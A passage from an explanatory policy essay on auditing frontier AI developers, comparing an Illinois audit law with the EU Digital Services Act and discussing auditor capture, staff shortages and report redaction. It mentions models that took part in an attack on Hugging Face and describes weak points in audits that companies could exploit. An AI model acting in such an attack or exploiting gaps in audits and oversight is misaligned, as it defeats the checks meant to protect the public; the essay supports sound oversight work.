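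The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, has an audit system much like the Illinois one. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, lists it among the precedents for the Illinois law. Very large platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks they create and pay an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. As in Illinois, the fee can't depend on the result. Many of the duties are as loosely worded as Article 55, so platforms have room to define what they require. In the first reports, which appeared in late 2024, some auditors judged compliance against benchmarks that the platforms had defined.

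Unlike Illinois's law, the Digital Services Act gives a platform whose audit finds problems a month to report how it will fix them or to justify not following the auditor's recommendations. In Illinois the auditor also makes recommendations, but the section on audits doesn't oblige the developer to answer them.

Money is also a problem for auditors who charge nothing. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report reposted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. The investigators spent them on a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings. But an investigator that needs this much help from the company under investigation may struggle to continue if the company withdraws it, and a model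 could conceivably miss faults in other models from its family.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several safeguards against capture. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an "auditor of auditors" like the board that has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors' need to protect their reputations already provides some protection, since Arthur Andersen collapsed because it had approved Enron's books. But it collapsed only after Enron did, and an AI auditor's mistake might be discovered only through the disaster that the audit was supposed to prevent.

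### Too few people who can do it

Most people who can judge a frontier evaluation work for the developers or for a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. This shortage is the trade groups' best argument against the Illinois audit, and it applies to every design here. Some safeguards against capture would make it worse. For example, a two-year ban on auditing a former employer would exclude many of the people who best understand that company's models.

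But the Illinois law covers so few developers that a dozen teams could audit all of them every year. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that firms work together when no single one has all the necessary skills. An accounting firm could check the company's controls, for example, while a group such as SecureBio judged the biology tests.

Running tests takes more people than checking records, and continuous embedded assessment takes even more because the work doesn't end. The two embedded pilots involved only a few people for a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone can staff permanent teams at every leading company. Requiring every large developer to have an audit can help, because researchers are more likely to leave a developer for an auditing firm if the law guarantees work there.

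Scarcity also affects the quality of audits in a way that outsiders may not notice. A compliance audit doesn't strictly need anyone who understands elicitation, since an accountant can check that a company held the meetings its framework promised. The Illinois Act tries to prevent audits without such people by requiring auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, but it doesn't require those people to lead the audit.

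### What the auditor may publish

Redaction keeps dangerous or commercially sensitive details out of public reports, but a company could also use it to remove whatever embarrasses it.

The Illinois Act lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why. They must publish a summary and the redacted report within 30 days. They send the state the same redacted copy, and officials who ask for the auditor's report receive it subject to the same redactions. Officials deciding whether to sue may therefore know no more about the audit than the public does.

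Charnock and colleagues propose a better arrangement for embedded assessors. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The assessors would keep editorial control, so nobody could remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and would tell readers whether redactions affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body.

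*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes publishing a shortened version of the audit report and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Illinois could adopt this with little difficulty because its Act already exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests.

Companies may resist because audits create evidence that regulators could use. Cooley warns clients that a report could become a "roadmap" for regulators by exposing gaps between policy and practice, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets clients keep communications with their lawyers secret. A company worried about this might prefer an auditor who writes little down. But Illinois developers must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. If the model causes serious harm in that time, investigators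 will be able to look in the report for what the auditor knew.
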